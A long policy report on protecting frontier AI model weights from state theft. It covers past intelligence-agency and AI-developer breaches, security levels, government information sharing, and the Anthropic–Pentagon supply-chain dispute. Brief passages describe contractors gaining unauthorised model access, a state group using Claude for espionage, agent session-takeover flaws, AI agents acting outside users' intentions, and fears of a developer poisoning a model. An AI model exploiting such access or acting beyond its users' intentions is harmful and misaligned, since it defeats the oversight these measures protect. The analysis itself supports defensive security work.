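The breach matters for vetting, one of the most useful services agencies can offer a developer. Researchers who apply for clearances have to give the government information that a foreign service could use to blackmail or recruit them. A rival state that stole the files would learn who works on the most sensitive projects and how to pressure them.

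The NSA and the CIA are far more capable than OPM, but both lost some of their most dangerous software. From August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. North Korea used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. Russia used it a month later in NotPetya, which caused $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. The NSA had kept the flaw secret for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool.

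In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former engineer in the agency's hacking unit, of stealing them. An internal CIA task force found that users had shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and that its hackers had prioritized building cyber weapons over securing them. It also concluded that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them.

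Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had broken into classified systems within hours. If he is right, a commercial developer's model could quickly find weaknesses even in networks that the government isolates and guards.

These losses are a stronger argument against giving agencies custody of model weights than against other forms of government help. An agency that failed to protect its own tools can still know how foreign services attack, and its staff can still test a developer's defences. But moving weights from a company to an agency would not by itself make them safer. The CIA failed to protect a valuable collection of files even though it had every reason to be careful and the files' users were a small, vetted group.

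### What has happened at AI developers

Known incidents at AI developers have been less dramatic. Many of them involved people who already had some access.

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed new technology. Executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out more than a year later, when the New York Times reported the breach in 2024. According to the Times, the hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models.

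From May 2022, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied text from confidential files into the notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips, networks and software of the supercomputers on which Google trains AI models. Ding was also working with Chinese technology companies at the time, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at an American office to hide that Ding was in China. Google began asking questions in December 2023, after noticing further uploads, and only then discovered the earlier ones. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

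Google had rebuilt its network after Aurora to stop outsiders from moving around inside it, but Ding was an insider with a legitimate login and an approved laptop. His theft went undetected for about 19 months, far longer than either Microsoft breach, although he carried it out alone with ordinary office software. He took technical secrets rather than weights, and better limits on large transfers would have done little to stop him.

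OpenAI caught another suspected insider much faster. Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that an engineer faces charges of secretly installing a recording device. PCWPlus' *Vécépapírba csomagolt lehallgatókészüléket találtak az OpenAI vezetői tárgyalójában* reports that OpenAI found the device on 30 September, two days after someone had hidden it, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room. The company traced it to the engineer with its own AI tools, then dismissed the engineer and alerted the FBI. The charge alone does not show whether the recordings were meant for a foreign state, a competitor or someone else.

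In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key that let them use the company's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic closed the gap within a day, but only after an outside tip. By then the route had been open for several weeks and had given access to Mythos Preview for about two. The contractors could query the model but did not take its weights. A state that placed a few people with the same suppliers could have gained the same access.

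Outsiders with far fewer resources than a state have also got in. CBS News reported in September 2026 that researchers from Hacktron, a security company, had found a way into OpenAI.

Some spies may try to get hired. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so, as Constantin reported. It also warned that state-backed groups could put pressure on employees after they joined. A company can often detect a false identity by itself, but it is much harder to spot a real employee whose family a foreign government has threatened.

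### How secure are the leading developers now?

The Financial Times revealed in December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. On this assessment, neither company could count on stopping even an ordinary state operation. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the paper they were "not even fully" at SL3.

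According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The criticism is fair, because outsiders cannot see many of the measures that separate SL3 from SL4. But the assessments could be too generous as well as too harsh, since a reviewer without access can miss a forgotten test account, like the one that let Midnight Blizzard into Microsoft, as easily as a good defence. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account.

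Anthropic's own description of its security supports the more pessimistic view. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's 186-page document, summarises what Anthropic says about protecting its model weights. The current safeguards are designed to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer, itself included, was secure against these attackers.

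Anthropic's standard does not cover many of the employees whom a foreign service would most like to recruit. Until May 2025, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). A revised footnote then excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defined as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An insider needs no special skill to meet that definition. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a company that met only Anthropic's standard would probably fall just short of SL3, as the reviews found.

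Anthropic originally justified excluding "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" from its policy by saying that tests should confirm that the model would not make such attackers much more dangerous, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. That may have been reasonable for a model whose main danger was helping amateurs build weapons, since a large state already has weapons scientists. It is much less convincing for a model that can find new software flaws or speed up AI research, because any state would want those abilities. The same post questions how the standard treats Amazon and Google, whose resources are comparable to a state's.

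Anthropic expects the problem to get worse for three reasons. First, each new data centre gives attackers another place to try, and some companies that provide computing power have weaker security than others. Second, AI helps attackers, and Anthropic thinks it is improving faster than defences are. Third, as developers check customers more strictly and guard against distillation, misusing a model through its normal service becomes harder, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

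Anthropic's main controls include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, a ban on unapproved software, and hourly login checks for the most powerful accounts. These sensible measures make theft slower and easier to notice, but they fall well short of SL5. Anthropic also blacked out caveats about six of its ten listed controls, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

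Developers are also adding physical barriers and hiring former officials. According to Constantin, OpenAI has turnstiles and tented areas inside its offices, while Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence services to monitor its employees. Hiring former officials gives a company their experience and habits without giving an agency any say. But the officials' knowledge of particular foreign operations goes out of date, and the law forbids them to pass on secrets they learned in government.

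Two former officials quoted by the Financial Times proposed different remedies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said that developers could do much more and that someone should require them to. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wanted companies to isolate their systems, tighten control of suppliers and restrict staff access, and also asked the government to share secret threat assessments and expertise. Only Rosen's last proposal needs a government agency. The others need money and a willingness to develop models more slowly. Companies at or below SL3 still have much of this work to do, so the lack of government help is probably not their main obstacle for now.

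### What known breaches can and cannot show

Famous breaches make companies look more helpless than they are, because companies that repel a state attack rarely announce it and often never learn who the attacker was. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, did disclose one. In November 2023 an intruder, whom the company believed to be working for a state, used stolen logins to enter its internal wiki and later its source code store. Cloudflare noticed after nine days and shut the intruder out the next day. It credited its hardware keys and strict limits on each login with keeping the intruder away from customer data.

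Undetected thefts distort the record in the opposite direction. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as a bank would notice missing money, and an intelligence service has good reason to keep the theft secret.

The absence of a known theft can't be strong evidence that a model is safe unless most thefts are discovered. To use invented figures, suppose someone initially thinks it 50 per cent likely that a state has stolen a particular model, and that half of such thefts come to light. If nobody has reported a theft, the probability falls only to about 33 per cent: (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5). If only a fifth of thefts come to light, it falls to about 44 per cent.

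AI developers probably have some advantage over Microsoft, because they mainly have to protect a few large files, while Microsoft runs email for much of the world. But hackers have also stolen small, valuable secrets. Microsoft's stolen signing key was a tiny file that should have been among its best-guarded possessions. RSA, a security company, kept the secret values behind its login tokens on one server, and Chinese hackers copied them in 2011. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2021 that RSA's staff had already spotted the intruders and were chasing them through the network when they copied the values.

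Weights are harder to steal than such keys because they are larger, but their size is less of an obstacle to insiders. If the CIA task force's upper estimate is right, Schulte took 34 terabytes of data, which is more than the size of a frontier model.

The trading firms Aschenbrenner cites have kept their methods secret, but there is little sign that a major intelligence service has ever made stealing those methods its first priority. Their success is therefore poor evidence that a company could hold out against a state prepared to spend a billion dollars.

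The breaches have the same limitation, because a state has no reason to use its best methods while easier ones, such as guessing passwords or using stolen contractor logins, still work. Most of these cases therefore show how companies with ordinary weaknesses fare against state hackers, not how a company that had fixed those weaknesses would fare against an all-out effort.

No developer has reached SL5, with or without help from government agencies, so nobody can compare the two approaches directly. The closest comparison is with defence companies, which employ cleared staff and follow government security rules but have also lost secrets. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers in China steal data on military aircraft, including Boeing's C-17 transport plane. These losses don't prove that the rules failed to help, because defence companies attract more state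 attacks than most companies. A better test would compare the classified and ordinary networks of the same company, but governments keep most of what happens on classified networks secret.

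## What help can agencies give while the company keeps custody?

US agencies have warned private companies about foreign hackers for years without holding the companies' data or running their networks. Most of this help is advice and occasional testing, and a company can turn it down. The main law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its section *Sharing of information by the Federal Government*, in the U.S. Code, requires officials to have procedures for sharing classified warnings with people who hold clearances and declassified ones with other companies. The Director of National Intelligence and three departments set out those procedures in *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016).

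### How a warning reaches a developer

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that a foreign intelligence unit has built a fake login page to trick engineers at an AI developer. The company needs the page's address and the names of the targeted engineers. But the intercept also reveals whose messages the NSA can read, so the agency classifies it.

An analyst then tries to write a "tearline", a version that keeps the useful facts but leaves out the source. Under the 2016 procedures, the agency that collected the information has the final say over its release, even if another agency wants to share it. But if only a few foreign officers know the page's address, publishing it could show them that someone is listening. The NSA might then wait until the page is in wider use, or send a general warning about fake login pages, which would be of little use to a competent company.

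Next, officials decide whom to tell. They open a formal case and agree on which agency will contact the target, with one deadline for opening the case and another for giving notice. They can drop the matter early if the information is too vague. Later, they can still record a "No Notify" decision if a warning would endanger an operation, they lack the staff, or they have no secure way to reach the company. They have to write down the reason, but the company may never learn that they considered warning it.

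The FBI is often the agency that contacts the company. It keeps a shared tracking system, Cyber Guardian, so that several agencies don't approach the same victim separately. It can brief a company's staff in person and give them temporary clearances to see particular classified details. It also sends unclassified notices to wider audiences, some describing a threat in general terms and others giving technical details that a company can act on immediately.

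An agency's warning sometimes fails to reach an organization's leaders. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers were in its network. According to a 2016 New York Times investigation, the call went to a technical support contractor who wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI, and the committee's leaders did not learn of the intrusion for about seven months.

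A developer that receives the warning can block the address, search its records for anyone who visited the page, and reset their logins. The 2015 Act lets a company use shared information to monitor and defend its own systems, or another organisation's with written consent. The company must keep the information secure and follow any limits on passing it on. It has no duty to act on a warning, and the Act does not permit it to damage the attacker's machines. Under the U.S. Code, receiving shared information gives the company no right to similar information later.

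### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act matters most for information that companies send to the government or to one another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a company that shares threat information as the Act allows is protected from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust claims, and the information is exempt from public disclosure laws. The Act also limits what agencies may do with the information.

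The antitrust protection is especially useful to frontier developers because they are direct competitors. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advised them to compare suspicious activity across companies, but company lawyers usually discourage cooperation between competitors.

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the Act's protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. Industry groups want Congress to extend the law to 2035 through the annual defence bill. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has refused a long extension unless it also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

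The lapses seem to have done little immediate damage. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that sharing had not changed much, although the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Agencies can also warn companies without the Act, as they did before 2015.

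The Act's definitions may be a bigger problem for AI developers. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Distillation often involves ordinary-looking accounts that violate a developer's terms, so a lawyer could reasonably doubt whether the Act covers reports about it. Daniel thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI developers need but wanted Congress to add distillation explicitly.

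### What the existing channels have achieved

CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends technical signs of attack, such as malicious web addresses, directly to participants' machines. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. In a 2025 report, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but that most of the increase came from a single company.

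The counts are weak evidence of protection. An address that a state attacker used last month against a bank may never appear in an attack on an AI developer, and a patient attacker can register a new one for each target. The same inspector general (2022) had found limited progress in improving the quality of the information. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the Act had helped sharing, but it relied on similar measures of activity.

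The evidence is better for specific and timely warnings. In 2023 CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings to organisations after ransomware gangs had broken in but before they had locked the files. Some victims removed the intruders in time. CISA could act quickly because most of its tips came from private researchers and security firms and didn't need to be declassified. Warnings about a foreign intelligence service's plans are more likely to come from secret sources.

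CISA also runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a planning body it launched in 2021. Agencies and companies use it to write response plans before an attack and to exchange findings during one. In June 2024 it ran an exercise about an attack on an AI system, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the participants, and in January 2025 it published a guide to reporting such incidents. The collaborative depends on CISA, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts because of cuts in money and staff. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA in the government's newest AI security project.

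The NSA has more of the knowledge that companies lack. It opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in December 2020 to work with industry, mainly defence contractors. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reports that the centre offers free threat intelligence, a service that blocks connections to malicious sites, and checks of the machines a company exposes to the internet. In its first year the centre also disclosed critical flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which Microsoft could then fix for all its customers. The centre's chief told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that it was in contact with more than 1,000 partners by 2024.

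Companies supply much of the information in these exchanges. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the campaign, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out. A company can see what its customers and employees are doing, and an agency that can read foreign messages may know what an intelligence service wants, but neither can easily collect the other's information.

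Because there are so few frontier developers, agencies could also give each one more attention than most recipients of government warnings get. The Pentagon's cyber crime centre, DC3, counted only 26 analyst meetings and outreach sessions with individual defence companies in its 2025 report, in an industry with thousands of firms. With five or six AI developers, 26 sessions would be enough to meet each one about every ten to twelve weeks.

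### The NSA playbook and other plans for AI

The NSA set up an AI Security Center inside the Collaboration Center in 2023. Its early guidance was mostly for organisations that deploy AI systems, though it included advice on isolating model weights. By October 2026 the NSA listed a Super Intelligence Security Center in the same place. The NSA (2026) and other agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intentions during training or testing. These practices mainly address the behaviour of a company's own models rather than foreign theft. The NSA also has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The agency therefore has something to gain from these relationships too.

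The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, introduced in the House in June 2025, addressed the threat of theft more directly. It would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced models and the data centres that hold them. Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young sponsored a Senate version, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*.

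The House bill would also have required the NSA to say which levels of security, if any, needed substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government setting. The agency would have had to send Congress a first report within 90 days and a final one, with a public version, within 270.

The bill did not become law, but Congress included a shorter version in the annual defence act as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), enacted on 18 December 2025. Section 6601 requires the NSA to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance must identify weaknesses in AI systems, the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most, and ways to detect and recover from attacks. Companies may take part voluntarily, and the NSA can provide computing resources for joint work.

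Section 6601 sets no deadline, requires no report to Congress, and omits the original bill's question about which security levels need government involvement. If the original bill had become law on the same day, the NSA's final report would have been due by mid-September 2026, and the public would now have the agency's view on whether protecting AI developers from state attackers requires government partnership. The NSA may instead share the guidance at a classified level with recipients it chooses, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is finished or good.

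The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another channel, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Banks and power companies already exchange warnings through such centres, which they largely run themselves. It is unclear whether the AI centre has begun work. The White House has since created a narrower clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, it collects software flaws found by advanced AI models, and the Treasury helps to manage it. Fixing those flaws would protect developers along with everyone else, but Gold Eagle was not designed to warn a developer that a particular foreign service is targeting it.

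*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, went further. It proposed that the president declare AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector and name a lead agency to offer security services designed for developers. The proposal follows the example of an Energy Department programme in which electricity companies install sensors on their networks and government analysts compare the data with secret intelligence. A similar programme could help a developer notice a state attacker early. It would also let the government continuously monitor the company's network traffic, which is closer to guarding the company than to advising it.

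In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed resident inspectors at AI companies, modelled on those at nuclear plants, and regular government interviews with employees. These would mostly inform the government about the company. They could improve security if inspectors reported poor practice, but a company that wants help against foreign spies would have little reason to choose them over briefings and tests.

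### Borrowed testers, vetting and hardware checks

A developer could let an agency attack its systems as a test while keeping control of them. The company would set the rules, and the testers would hand over their findings and leave. CISA already does this for some organisations that ask. In one test, which it described in November 2024, its team got into a critical infrastructure organisation's systems through a tool that an earlier security tester had left behind. In another, a CISA team stayed inside a federal agency's network for about five months before the agency found out.

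An agency's security tests can expose neglect, and would probably find plenty at developers at or below SL3. They are less convincing as tests of SL5, because an agency that used its best secret methods would reveal them to the company's security team, and so has good reason to hold some back.

It is harder for companies to get government help with vetting staff. Some information-sharing programmes make a participating company's staff eligible for clearances, but these let a few security specialists read secret warnings and do not screen the researchers who work with the model. Nuclear power is a better precedent. Plant operators send applicants' fingerprints to the FBI through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, receive any criminal record, and decide for themselves whom to admit. Congress could give AI developers the same access to FBI record checks.

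If an agency checked applicants' criminal records, the company would still decide whom to hire. But criminal records are little help in detecting spies, because a capable intelligence service prefers recruits who have none. Intelligence that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer would be useful. If the FBI passed this on, though, it could expose a source, and the applicant might lose a job because of a secret report that could be wrong. A full clearance process at least gives people some right of appeal.

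Hardware inspection raises fewer problems of this kind. A company could send samples of its chips and network cards to a government laboratory and keep everything that holds its weights. However, the laboratory may have to destroy a chip to examine it, and later deliveries could be compromised even if the sample is clean. Agencies find it easier to name suppliers to avoid. The Federal Communications Commission publishes a list of risky communications equipment that includes products from Huawei and ZTE. RAND wanted a short list of trusted suppliers instead, but officials could be blamed if a supplier on that list turned out to be compromised.

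### Hiring the experts instead

Developers have also recruited some of this expertise, and not only for their security teams. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA. Constantin reported that Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

Hiring former officers can help a company make better use of government warnings. A former FBI agent would recognise a genuine call from the bureau, ask the right questions and know who to call back, none of which the Democratic National Committee's contractor could do. For measures such as screening staff and planning searches, hiring former officers may replace most of what an agency would otherwise teach.

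But a former officer has no access to new intercepts or government files. Even a former NSA director needs a current clearance, sponsored by a government agency, to read a secret warning. These specialists are also few and in demand elsewhere. If developers recruit the best of them from agencies that are already losing staff, they may weaken the agencies they hope will warn them.

### How much of the gap remains

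Delay in discovering a theft matters more for model weights than for most stolen property. A bank that learns of a theft after a week may still freeze the money, but a developer can't get back a copy of its weights, so by then it can only prepare for the consequences.

A company can make late warnings more useful by limiting how fast a thief can copy its model weights. RAND's suggested SL4 limit would allow no more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size to leave a protected site in a year. If the limit held and the thief had access to only one site, a warning that took two months to declassify would arrive before the thief had copied 1 per cent of the model. Without such a limit, the same warning might come after the thief had copied the whole file. Agency warnings therefore help most when a company has already done the expensive engineering needed to enforce a limit. They do much less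 to protect algorithmic secrets, because a person can reveal those in a single conversation.

Agencies also keep some software flaws secret so they can use them against foreign targets. Under a process the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of telling the manufacturer against the intelligence they would lose. Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government disclosed 39 flaws to manufacturers in 2023, including 10 that it had earlier decided to keep. The government did not say how many it was still keeping.

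How much this secrecy harms a developer depends on whether foreign services find the same flaws. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 unreported flaws for RAND in 2017 and estimated that outsiders independently found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of them in a year. If the overlap with foreign services' collections is also that small, disclosing every flaw that American agencies withhold would fix few of the ones China uses. AI has probably weakened this argument for secrecy, because governments and companies are more likely to find the same flaws when many of them can search the same code with similar models. Each flaw an agency withholds then becomes more dangerous to the companies it is advising.

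If a developer has already done its own work, these forms of help could together bring it to SL4 and somewhat beyond. SL5 also requires things that only agencies have, and this help supplies some of them. It is strongest on warnings of foreign plans, and realistic attack tests could be added if the NSA agreed to them. It is weakest on information about individual employees and trustworthy suppliers.

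Voluntary help can't meet all of a developer's needs. A developer can't require an agency to give a warning, run a test or disclose a flaw, and it can't plan its defences around intelligence that the agency may withhold without saying so. Agency advice doesn't give private guards the means to stop an armed raid by a foreign state, or give an employer the powers of a criminal investigator. Competitors that receive the same warning are also free to ignore it.

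## What have AI developers and security agencies agreed with each other since 2024?

Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta have all agreed to supply AI models to US defence, intelligence or nuclear agencies. Most of the agreements are ordinary purchases, which give the company money and a powerful customer but hardly any help protecting its model weights.

The companies first had to relax their own rules. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military use in January 2024, The Intercept reported. That June, Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected agencies use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence. Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

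| Date | Company and partner | What the government received | Security help for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta, with defence agencies and contractors | Permission to use Llama, whose weights were already public | None announced |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, through Palantir and Amazon | Claude as a service on networks cleared for secret data | None announced |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, with Anduril | Better systems for detecting and stopping drones | None announced |
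| January 2025 | OpenAI, with Los Alamos National Laboratory | A copy of a model on the laboratory's supercomputer | Protection for that copy only |
| June and July 2025 | OpenAI, then Anthropic, Google and xAI, with the Pentagon | Trial AI systems, worth up to $200 million per company | None announced |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Google, xAI and OpenAI, with the Pentagon | Chatbots for military staff on a platform called GenAI.mil | None announced |
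| February to May 2026 | xAI, OpenAI and Google, with the Pentagon | Models on classified networks | Clearances for some staff |

Palantir sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and Anduril makes drones and other weapons. Anthropic reached the agencies through Palantir because Palantir already had approval to handle secret data on Amazon's cloud. An analyst could ask Claude a question inside Palantir's software without the question reaching Anthropic.

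Meta's arrangement left it with the least influence over how its model was used. Meta gave American agencies legal permission to use Llama, but anyone could already download the weights, so it had no practical way to stop anybody. Reuters had reported days earlier that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version. Meta did not receive one of the 2025 awards, though it agreed with Anduril that May to develop headsets for soldiers.

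The $200 million figure is the most the Pentagon can pay under each award. By making four awards of the same size, the Pentagon also made sure it would not depend on one supplier, which became important when it fell out with Anthropic.

### A copy of the weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists there and at the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, could then use the model. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

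The government holds a working copy, but OpenAI still owns the model, keeps the original and decides what to train next. The agreement is weak evidence against the idea that holding a copy gives a government control of the company, because the laboratory wanted a research tool and had no reason to seek a say over OpenAI's other customers.

Putting a copy of its model weights at Los Alamos did little for OpenAI's own security. The laboratory's armed guards and cleared staff protect only what is on site, and the same weights remain on the company's commercial machines. The copy also gives spies another target. Los Alamos has had security lapses too, such as in 2000, when two hard drives of nuclear weapons data disappeared from a vault and were later found behind a photocopier.

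### What the companies got for their security

Anthropic's experience is the best documented because it ended in court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that a Pentagon agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a firm to work on classified projects. In June 2025, the government also approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified data.

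Vetting of this kind probably improves a company's habits, but its purpose is to protect the government's secrets. Officials who approve the system an agency uses to run Claude don't have to inspect the machines Anthropic uses to train its next model, which are what a foreign intelligence service would most like to reach. Despite its clearance, Anthropic still lacked protection against the strongest states in 2026.

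Two other partnerships gave companies technical help. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a filter that recognises dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a civilian testing institute in the Commerce Department examine their models before release. In 2025 the institute found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Neither project was meant to stop the theft of model weights.

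### The limits Anthropic would not drop

By 2025 American agencies were using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work with fewer restrictions than the public one. Its terms allowed agencies to use it for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

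According to the Northern District of California's order, Anthropic relied on officials to follow these limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with data about Americans. Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, for three months and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

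Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon AI contract include the clause. On 24 February he met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial emergencies, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile the Pentagon's threat to label Anthropic a danger to national security with its threat to treat the company as essential to it.

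Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

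The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive computer systems if an adversary might sabotage them. A 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, defines risk more broadly. Both seem to have been written to address covert tampering, but Anthropic had stated its objections openly.

The dispute over military contracts affected Anthropic's work well beyond the military. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Claude, and the NNSA, which had helped Anthropic with a safety measure, its nuclear filter, sent the company stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the dispute. Anthropic told the court that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

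### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two places because the two laws send challenges to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude while the California order was in force.

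On 27 August, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The court found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included the Pentagon's justification, a four-page memo that Michael wrote on the first working day after Hegseth announced the outcome. In it, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The rules required the Pentagon's intelligence chief to assess the risk, but Michael, who was also the negotiator, did so. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were very close to a deal.

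The government had also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government argued that the company might poison a future version. Judge Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

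The judge did not tell the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Both sides accepted that it could choose its suppliers and end contracts lawfully.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from a website that follows AI lawsuits, summarises their reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Anthropic shapes what each new version of Claude will do, so the majority considered its good intentions irrelevant. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not help its case either, because the Pentagon will need new versions.

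The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. The two courts ruled on different designations, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with the California court's reading of the 2010 law. But their accounts of the government's motive are hard to reconcile, because both designations came from the same officials in the same week.

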